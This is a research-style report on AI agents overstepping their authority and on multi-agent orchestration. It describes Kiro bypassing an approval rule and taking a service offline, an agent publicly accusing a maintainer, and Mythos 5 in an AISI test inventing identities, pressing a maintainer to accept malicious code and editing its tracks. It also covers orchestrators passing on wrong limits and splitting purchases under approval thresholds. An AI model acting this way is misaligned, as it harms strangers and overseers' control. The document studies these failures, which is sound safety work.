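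In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with elevated access inherited from an engineer there. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass this rule. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption in a matter of months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards.

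In their November 2026 taxonomy of incidents, Wang and colleagues observe that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in an approval process as well as a set of permissions. The engineer's access reflected trust in the engineer's own judgment, and Kiro obtained it simply by working on the engineer's behalf.

They class the case as an overextension of delegated authority, a category that covers 44 of their 695 incidents. In 28 of the 44, the agent had a high degree of autonomy. The category is rather broad, and also includes a case in which Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored copies of material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copilot's access was legitimate at first, and Copilot did nothing to widen it, but the access wrongly continued after the owners withdrew it.

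In a much larger group of 261 incidents, 91 of them at high autonomy, an agent crossed a boundary within its current task. The incidents come from two public databases that depend on news reports, so, like the complaints on Reddit, they overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between their counts. When they checked a random sample of 280 incidents that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, though all 23 fitted the existing categories.

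### When the intended route is blocked

An agent that meets an obstacle can stop, ask, or look for another way. People usually want it to look for another way, for instance when a website is down and another has the same information. But the same persistence leads to overreach when somebody put the obstacle there on purpose, as with the locked files in Lim and Neo's tests.

In one incident described by Wang and colleagues, an agent built on OpenClaw had the task of contributing code to an open-source project. The volunteer maintainer rejected its submission because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and went beyond its task by publishing a post that accused him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

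The most thoroughly investigated case of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the abilities of advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

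On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. It stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within about an hour. A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes Mythos 5 as available only by invitation.

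In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

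None of this succeeded. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

The agents also used each other's work, although AISI was testing them separately. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

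Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. But some runs built on earlier ones, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. The 21% therefore isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions if each run started from scratch.

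### AISI's explanation

AISI concluded that the agent acted this way to complete its assigned task. It kept looking for methods that would work, and some of those it found involved deceiving people, which nobody had told it to do.

The difficulty of the task contributed to this behaviour, as did errors in the prompt. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a way that led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the misconfiguration can't be the full explanation.

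AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to target people. It admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, but AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. It also had not told the agents not to exploit open internet access or manipulate people. Before this, it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

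These actions were out of scope even though they were not prohibited. Someone who asks an agent to solve a simulated puzzle has not agreed to an attack on strangers, and AISI had no authority over the open-source project to give the agent. The misconfigured prompts are a better excuse, because there the testers' own words directed the agent beyond the intended task. Even so, finding an unorthodox solution inside a simulated network is very different from inventing people to deceive a volunteer.

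AISI cautioned that it had observed a small number of events under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their secure environment. It was also unclear when the agent recognised that its actions were affecting the real world, or how far it treated them as part of a fictional exercise.

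In its first report, in August, AISI planned finer controls on network access, monitoring that could block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, covering close to four million messages according to iTnews. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring, and Anthropic noted the same day that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. These changes all concern the environment, so they would limit the damage whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. That is sensible because the reason is still so uncertain.

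### Real people or part of the exercise?

In the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests that it treated them as characters in the test. If that was a reasonable inference from what it had seen, the incident was largely a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in an AISI follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

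The researchers summarized the record of the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. They then made edited versions of this summary by adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

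After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three samples in which Mythos 5 ignored a plain prohibition, and these are troubling. But in the other 22, the prohibition stopped an attack that no amount of evidence about the victim had stopped. With only 25 samples, the true rate of ignoring it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. People would also normally put a prohibition in their own message or in the system's standing instructions, where the model may be more likely to follow it than in a summary.

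Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often continued attacks in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

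Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning favoured conclusions that would make it acceptable to continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most, even more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't seem to be the reason. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

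That last observation is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model could support that conclusion with good evidence and needed bad arguments only to conclude the opposite. We would expect one-sided errors from any reasoner that had reached the wrong conclusion, whether because it was inclined to finish the task or because it had been trained largely in simulations. A more telling observation is that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, although the evidence had not shifted towards that conclusion.

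A simpler possible explanation is that in many runs the agent continued because it never considered whether it could harm real people or systems. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about such harm. The direct questions may have produced better answers simply by raising the issue.

### Other models and earlier incidents

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a cyber security challenge with a specified target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its output for the runs where it did not.

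| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
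| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than the other model's because GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. The later OpenAI models did go further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than either of its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, though, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have acted differently than it would on the real internet.

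Anthropic's models improved markedly after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested.

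Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic considered Mythos 5's behaviour severe. The company had also found overreach in its own tests, going back to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the test instructions described the agent's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the agent connected to the internet.

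Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The transcripts came mostly from tests and training runs, so the search provides little evidence of how often customers' agents overreach.

### Competing explanations

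The simplest explanation is that people don't state the scope, and agents fill the gaps with whatever gets the job done. Benchmark tests by Yang and colleagues support this, since stating the limits eliminated out-of-scope actions. The 22 samples in which Mythos 5 stopped once the summary included an instruction not to attack also support it. But a lack of information can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it could say, when asked, that the attack was out of scope.

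A second explanation is that training rewards completion. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. If developers measure success only by the result, an agent that uses a stray credential gets as much reward as one that stays within its limits, and one that stops to ask may get none. An agent trained this way could learn to treat every obstacle as something to get around. It could also learn restraint in conversations, where developers train it to give responsible answers, but fail to apply that restraint during a long task. That would explain the gap between Mythos 5's statements and its actions.

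Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards this explanation but describe their evidence as relatively indirect, because they lack information about how the developers trained the models. Training is also unlikely to be the only influence, since the same model overreached far more often in some harnesses than in others in Qu and colleagues' benchmark.

The third explanation is that money, permissions and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to acquire them whatever it is trying to do. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In a modest form, it plainly explains partly how agents widen their access. An agent looking for a way to reach its goal will often find one that depends on a credential, because credentials make so many actions possible. This is how the PocketOS agent came to use the domain key.

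These incidents offer little support for the more worrying form of the argument, in which agents gather access before they need it and keep it afterwards. The PocketOS agent looked for a key only when it had a use for one, and Crane reports a single deletion made with it. The closest example is the Mythos 5 agent that left accounts for others to reuse, but those accounts were for the same challenge.

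Several of the cases can be explained without a motive, even an excessive drive to finish. Yue's agent had lost the condition that it should wait, and until she told it to stop, clearing old mail was a reasonable reading of the instructions that remained. Kiro worked with permissions that came with its assignment. The failure to separate its access from the engineer's explains how it could bypass the approval rule, but not why it chose such a drastic repair. Copilot kept access that should have expired. Anthropic's four incidents began when the testers gave the agent false information about where it was, but Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

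In the PocketOS incident, the overly broad token and the wrong guess about staging explain why the damage was so great, but not why the agent searched an unrelated file for a key instead of reporting the mismatch and waiting. Either the agent tends to keep going when blocked, or it did not see the key as off limits, and we can't tell which from a single incident.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

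The unstated-scope explanation is the easiest to test. Researchers can state the limits and run the same tasks again, as Yang and colleagues did. Any overreach that remains has another cause, though in long sessions researchers would also have to check that the limits survive compaction.

A developer could test the effect of training by giving the same tasks to one model at successive stages of its training. If overreach rises while the training rewards only finished tasks, and falls when the developer also penalises out-of-scope actions, the reward is at least part of the cause. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models because they see only the final version.

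If agents gather access because it could be useful later, they might take access that their current task does not require, which the other explanations do not predict. Suppose an agent comes across a powerful credential that would not help with its current task. An agent trying only to finish the task should ignore the credential, but one that gathers access for later use might copy it or keep it in its notes.

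Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by reversing the incentives, for example with a task that the agent can complete only by reaching a real person. If the agent then makes bad arguments that a simulated person is real, it is fitting its conclusions to the needs of the task. If it still calls everyone simulated, it more likely acquired the habit in training environments. To test whether the agent just hasn't considered harm, researchers could interrupt it mid-task, ask who the attack would affect, and then let it continue. An agent that had merely overlooked the harm should then stop the attack.

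All these experiments become less informative as models get better at recognising tests. Records of real use would avoid much of this problem, but they rarely contain the controlled comparisons these experiments need.

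## How does an agent that carries out tasks become one that directs other agents?

An executor becomes an orchestrator when it starts assigning work to other agents. Usually a person or company arranges this, by giving the agent a tool for starting subagents or by training the model to delegate. Agents in a group can also choose their own roles, and an agent with a fixed role can drift into another, including the coordinator's. There is far more evidence of agents being made orchestrators than of agents taking charge unasked.

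### A tool for delegating

A model starts a subagent in much the same way as it opens a file. Willison (2026) explains that the parent agent makes an ordinary tool call and waits for the response, and lists seven coding tools that supported subagents by March. In one session, Claude Code needed to find the code behind a feature of a blog, so it used a subagent. It wrote the subagent a prompt that listed four kinds of code to look for, suggested folders and keywords, and told it to search thoroughly.

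Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe this formally. Let *E* be the ordinary actions an agent can take, such as running a command or editing a file. An orchestrator's set of actions *O* then satisfies

*O* ⊇ *E* ∪ {Delegate(·), Finish(*y*)}.

Delegate starts a subagent and returns its report, and Finish ends the task with the answer *y*. At every step, an agent with all of these actions can either do the next piece of work itself or pass it on. The same model can therefore be an executor in a harness without Delegate and an orchestrator in one that includes it.

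AOrchestra, the system Ruan and colleagues built, takes away the ordinary actions and leaves only Delegate and Finish. Its orchestrator can't run a command itself, so it has to create a subagent for each piece of work. It defines every subagent by four things:

Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*),

where *I* is the instruction, *C* the background information the subagent receives, *T* its tools and *M* the model that runs it. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, use almost the same four: a role description, a model, a set of tools, and a context that includes the subtask. In both systems the orchestrator makes these choices while the task is running.

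Both definitions allow an orchestrator to give a subagent tools that the orchestrator itself lacks, so the power to delegate includes the power to grant access. SwarmBench's orchestrator can choose from all the tools in the system, and AOrchestra's assigns tools that it cannot use itself.

Ruan and colleagues let the orchestrator design its subagents because a fixed set takes a lot of human work to prepare and can't cover every subtask. Their results give developers a reason to do the same. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, their system, AOrchestra, solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, on the first attempt, compared with 66% for the best rival system using the same model. Across three benchmarks and three models, it came first in eight of nine comparisons. Mini-SWE won the other, which used DeepSeek V3.2 on programming tasks.

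AOrchestra's stated objective is to maximise the chance of success minus a weighted cost, which may include computation, time and money. The objective has no term for what the user authorised. An orchestrator that pursued it literally would give a subagent any extra tool that raised the chance of success by more than the weighted cost of using it.

Commercial products leave more of these decisions to the user. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. By default, it keeps at most six agent threads open at once, and its subagents can't start subagents of their own. OpenAI warns that letting them do so can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation.

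That documentation seems to predate a release on 22 June 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, reports that the release added a "proactive" mode, in which Codex may delegate whenever it judges delegation useful. Some users had complained about having to give permission to delegate at every turn, while administrators at large companies wanted a way to forbid delegation. The release gave both groups what they wanted, but by default Codex still delegates only when explicitly asked. Vaughan notes that how Codex decides when delegation is useful is poorly documented. Claude Code needs no such mode for custom subagents because it already hands them any task that matches their description.

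### Ten agents for one migration

Suppose a company's program relies on an outdated library for handling dates. A developer asks an agent to move all 400 affected files to a newer library, but to leave the payroll code alone until the end of the month. The agent starts ten subagents and gives each about forty files.

The orchestrator now makes decisions that the developer would have made herself if she had divided the work among ten colleagues. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists five: when to start subagents, whom to delegate to, how they should communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. The following list combines these with the settings that Gao and colleagues describe.

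| Decision | In the migration |
|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Start ten subagents or work through the files one by one |
| How to divide the work | Split by folder, by type of file or by difficulty |
| What to tell each subagent | Repeat the payroll condition in all ten prompts or only where it seems relevant |
| Which model to use | Give simple files to a cheaper model |
| What access to give | Allow changes to forty files or to the whole project |
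| How subagents communicate | Decide who edits a settings file that all ten parts depend on |
| Which results to accept | Choose between two ways of converting the same function |
| When to stop | Treat passing tests as enough or check the dates on real records |

Many of these choices are technical, and the developer may be glad to hand them over. But the instructions and access that the orchestrator gives each subagent affect whether it stays within what she authorized. If a subagent's forty files include payroll code and its prompt leaves out the payroll condition, the subagent can follow its instructions exactly and still exceed what she agreed to. Yue's agent lost a similar condition when the harness condensed a long session, but here the orchestrator could omit the condition just by writing a short prompt.

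OpenAI recommends parallel agents mainly for tasks that involve a lot of reading, such as exploration and summaries. Agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts, and a migration consists almost entirely of edits.

The decision to stop has received the least attention. In a curated collection of 84 works and systems, complete to 4 May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

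### Training a model to delegate

An agent with a tool for delegating may rarely use it. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, found that orchestrators often fell back on doing all the work in a single agent, and called this "serial collapse". *Kimi K2.5* describes how the company trained orchestrators to avoid this. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic document how their products delegate, but the material Zhang reviewed does not show whether they train models to coordinate other agents.

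Moonshot used reinforcement learning with a reward made up of three terms:

reward = λ₁ × *parallel* + λ₂ × *finish* + *success*.

The *success* term measures how well the orchestrator solved the whole task. The *parallel* term rewards it for starting subagents, and the *finish* term rewards it for the share of subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much these last two terms count. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, so any improvement had to come from better coordination.

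The *parallel* term adds a reward that keeps the orchestrator delegating early in training. An orchestrator that has never delegated will do it badly at first, so its early attempts may succeed no more often than working alone. If only success were rewarded, it might stop delegating before it became good at it.

But an orchestrator can earn that reward by starting lots of subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The *finish* term is supposed to prevent this, since a subagent is unlikely to complete a senseless subtask. This safeguard is imperfect because the orchestrator writes the subtasks and could make them trivially easy.

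Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero during training. Suppose the weights stayed, and an orchestrator could earn 1 point for success and up to 0.2 for starting subagents. An orchestrator that solved a small task alone would score 1, and one that solved it with needless subagents would score up to 1.2, so training would favour using them. Once the weights reach zero, both orchestrators score 1.

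Moonshot also changed how it counted the length of a run. At each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

If each file in the migration takes one step, a single agent needs 400 steps. Ten subagents working in parallel on forty files each finish in 41, including one step for the orchestrator to start them. If one subagent gets 310 files and the other nine get ten each, the work takes 311 steps, so a lopsided division saves little. The training prompts set tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time within the limits, but did not tell the model to work in parallel.

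The resulting model can direct up to 100 subagents, which make up to 1,500 tool calls and have no roles fixed in advance. Moonshot reports that this makes it up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The next version, released in April 2026, raised the limits to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*. The service now runs on Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*.

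Moonshot wanted the model to learn to delegate when a task divides well. Early in training, the model would have earned much of the same reward by learning that starting subagents is good in itself. Removing the bonus later takes away the incentive but may leave some of the habit, because training mainly suppresses behaviour that lowers the reward. Under Moonshot's way of counting, an unnecessary subagent adds nothing to the total as long as it finishes before the slowest one. None of the three reward terms depends on whether the user wanted subagents or what access the subagents received. Moonshot released K2.5 openly, so outside researchers could check for such a habit by giving the model small tasks that don't need dividing.

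*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also rewards parallel calls, along with correct answers, proper formatting and efficiency. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead trains the orchestrator and its subagents together and rewards them only for the outcome, although it also measures the time saved by parallel work. If this approach works as well as Moonshot's, developers have little reason to reward a model just for delegating.

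### How well models orchestrate

SwarmBench tests orchestrators on 400 problems in eight kinds of task, including downloading batches of files, searching the web for the contents of a table, and finding the cause of a system failure. The orchestrator has to create subagents, choose a model for each from a common pool, and combine what they return. It is not allowed to solve any part of a problem itself.

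OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5. Scores varied widely by task. GPT-5.4 scored 88 on batch downloads but only 10 on finding the cause of failures. Gao and colleagues also had a model judge the orchestration itself, and it consistently rated the orchestrators lower on combining results than on dividing or assigning the work. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best orchestrators can do now.

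Delegation did help. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 23.8 working alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator, although in that role it could also call on other models. Orchestrators also improved in several kinds of task when Gao and colleagues gave them notes from earlier runs, so instructions can provide part of the skill without further training.

On SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5's average score of 32.8 put it ninth out of ten. These results are consistent with training that taught it to run many subagents but taught it less well how to use them. The evidence is weak, though, because SwarmBench's harness differs from the one Moonshot used in training, and Kimi K2.5 came second on two of the three tasks that mainly test delegation. SwarmBench also can't show whether a model delegates too readily,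 because the orchestrator has to delegate.

### Agents that choose their own roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, March 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs in which groups of 4 to 256 agents worked on invented business tasks, such as reviewing a program's security or planning a migration. It mainly compares four protocols, which differ in how the agents get their roles. The table gives the scores, on a scale from 0.25 to 1, from a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini.

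| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns a role to each of the others | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns, see the finished work of those before them, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce a role, then decide in a second round | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

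The sequential protocol beat the shared one by 44%. In a larger test with 16 agents, it beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% with each of three stronger models. Dochkina concludes that people should give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, but not assign them roles.

The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. Agents in the sequential protocol choose their own roles, but they also see what the others have finished. Agents under a coordinator work in parallel and don't see each other's results. Either difference could explain the higher score.

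Another of Dochkina's tests suggests that seeing finished work matters more than choosing roles. When eight agents chose their own roles instead of receiving fixed ones, the score rose by 3.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell by 9.6% with GLM-5. GLM-5 still gained about 12% from the sequential protocol, in which agents also chose their roles but could see finished work. Testing a sequential protocol with assigned roles would settle which matters more.

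The hierarchies that Dochkina describes as forming spontaneously are chains of agents that depend on one another's work, not chains of command. If one agent writes a budget and another uses its figures, the second depends on the first, but the first has not told it to do anything. Dochkina measured the longest such chain, which grew from 1 to 2 as groups went from 4 to 64 agents, and from 1.22 on the easiest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest.

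Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments, but a new title gave an agent no power over the others. In one experiment under the sequential protocol, 60 agents contributed nothing, and 38 of them had chosen to withdraw. Only the coordinator directed other agents, and Dochkina had appointed it.

The quality scores also come from other language models rather than people, and all the tasks are synthetic. The study shows that agents can divide work without a manager, but it gives little reason to think that one of them will become the manager without being appointed.

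### Drifting into another role

In a team with assigned roles, an agent can start doing a colleague's job. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, November 2026) calls this role drift and defines it as a breach, in a single turn, of the contract that sets out what an agent's role allows. The agent's message may be sensible and even correct, but it uses authority that belongs to another role, as when a verifier finds an error and begins planning the repair.

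Maliha and colleagues suggest that drift happens because the agent's role description stays the same length while the shared conversation keeps growing. After many turns, the agent has read far more of other agents' planning, searching and checking than of its own instructions, and may begin to imitate those agents.

Their remedy, Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), checks each message before it enters the shared conversation. It first converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. It then calculates a drift score

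*E* = α*D*₁ + β*D*₂ + γ*D*₃ + δ*D*₄,

where the Greek letters are weights:

- *D*₁ measures how much of the vector lies outside the agent's own role, which Maliha and colleagues represent with descriptions and examples of that role.
- *D*₂ measures how much lies within the roles of other agents.
- *D*₃ adds up signs of forms of speech that the role does not allow, such as delegating or approving.
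- *D*₄ counts the contract's explicit rules that the message breaks, including duties it fails to carry out.

The system then calculates the nearest vector that stays within the agent's role, with a penalty for overlap with other roles, and has a model rewrite the message to match that vector. It scores the new version before releasing it. Suppose that during the migration, a subagent that should only run tests writes, "The payroll tests fail. Agent 4 should restore the old files." ATC would ideally cut the order to Agent 4 and keep the test result, so the orchestrator could decide what to do.

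Maliha and colleagues tested this with teams of ten and twelve agents on three benchmarks. ATC raised task scores by 5.4 to 9.6 points over the best alternative. The table shows the results for the most varied team, twelve agents running models from at least five families, on simulated office work that involves permissions and approvals.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Turns judged in role (%) |
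|---|---|---|
| One agent doing everything | 55.1 | 65.8 |
| Roles described in the prompt | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Fixed order of work | 66.8 | 78.2 |
| ATC | 76.4 | 93.5 |

The checks made each episode about 14% slower than the fixed order of work. When the researchers deliberately caused confusion, for example by routing a correct result through an agent with no authority to act on it, ATC still completed more tasks than the fixed order (68.4% compared with 55.2%).

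The rise in completed tasks is the most convincing result. A lower drift score would prove little, since ATC works by reducing that score. The share of turns in role is also hard to interpret, because an automated judge assigns it and some turns counted as out of role may have been poor work or a mismatch with the judge's rubric. With roles described only in the prompt, the judge counted about a third of turns as out of role. It counted a slightly larger share for the single agent, which had no colleagues whose authority it could take.

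Maliha and colleagues also argue from the 0.76 correlation between *D*₁ and *D*₂ that drifting agents move towards other roles rather than just away from their own. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions, because any part of a message that falls outside the agent's own role but inside another agent's adds to both measures.

The two studies may use "role" for different things, which could explain why these results seem to contradict Dochkina's advice against assigning roles. In Dochkina's experiments, a role is mostly a kind of expertise, and an agent can switch from architect to analyst with little loss. In the office benchmark, roles determine who may approve a change, so an agent that switches roles can remove a deliberate check. Fixed roles are more valuable in the second case, even if they make the agents less flexible.

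### Evidence that agents take charge unasked

There is plenty of evidence of agents directing other agents, but in nearly every case someone gave them that role. Ruan and colleagues built an orchestrator that can only direct other agents, Moonshot trained an orchestrator, and Gao and colleagues required every model they tested to delegate. Kimi's users also choose whether to use its swarm of agents, which K2.5 offered as a separate mode.

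In the middle case, a user has agreed to delegation in general but not to a particular instance of it. Codex in its proactive mode and Claude Code with custom subagents are examples. A developer who turns on proactive mode has accepted that the agent may start a helper, but she hasn't agreed to ten of them or to every kind of access they might receive. The product documentation has no data on how often delegation in these products goes beyond what users expected.

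The study of role drift comes closest to measuring agents that take over their teams. One of the ten standard roles in its teams is a coordinator, so some of the drift may well have been other agents giving orders. But Maliha and colleagues do not report how much of the drift was of this kind, and an agent that gives one order has not necessarily taken over.

Outside the laboratory, unsanctioned delegation made up 0.6% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit. This figure is hard to interpret because users may not notice when an agent delegates. In the UK incident, an agent invited others to collaborate and left material that later agents used. Nobody had asked it to do this, but it had no control over what the other agents did with its offer.

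A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent a tool for starting subagents and tasks that it can easily finish alone, then count how often it delegates and record what access it passes on. Repeating the tasks with an instruction to work alone would separate a tendency to delegate when nobody has mentioned it from a willingness to delegate against orders. Running both versions on a model before and after training like Moonshot's would show whether rewarding parallel work makes either behavior more common.

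## What goes wrong when an agent coordinates others?

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent ran a delete command that destroyed most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full file-system access that the user's request had never authorized. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a reason to measure how coordination affects whether agents stay within a user's limits. In their tests, agents working alone took actions the user had withheld permission for in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for agents working under a supervising agent.

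An orchestrator can make any mistake that a single agent can, but it also passes its mistakes on to other agents as instructions. Its subagents usually can't see the original request, so they have little chance of noticing these mistakes.

### One misreading reaches every subagent

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. It warns that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system. If an orchestrator divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the error affects every agent below it.

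In one of their invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Each does its job competently with the number it received. An agent could misread a limit in the same way. In the date-library migration, the orchestrator might take "the payroll code" to mean the payroll folder, although some payroll code is stored elsewhere. All ten subagents would then work with the same wrong boundary, and none would have the developer's original sentence to check it against.

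This isolation is often deliberate. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files it receives. Information is also lost when a subagent reports back. *SemaClaw* (2026) explains that an orchestrator gets a subagent's result without the reasoning behind it, which keeps the orchestrator's context short. In a case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent could not open a World Bank page because the site barred robots. It didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept making requests that failed for the same reason.

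Errors that pass between agents can take a while to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it.

### Harmless parts of an unauthorized whole

Suppose a manager lets an agent spend up to $5,000 on office equipment, and the agent tells each of ten subagents to make an $800 purchase. Each purchase looks reasonable, but the total is $8,000. A subagent could discover the breach only if it knew both the limit and what the other nine were spending.

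Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which an inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 because anything above $10,000 needs the finance chief's approval. That agent is evading the rule, but an orchestrator could produce the same pattern unintentionally by dividing up a large order.

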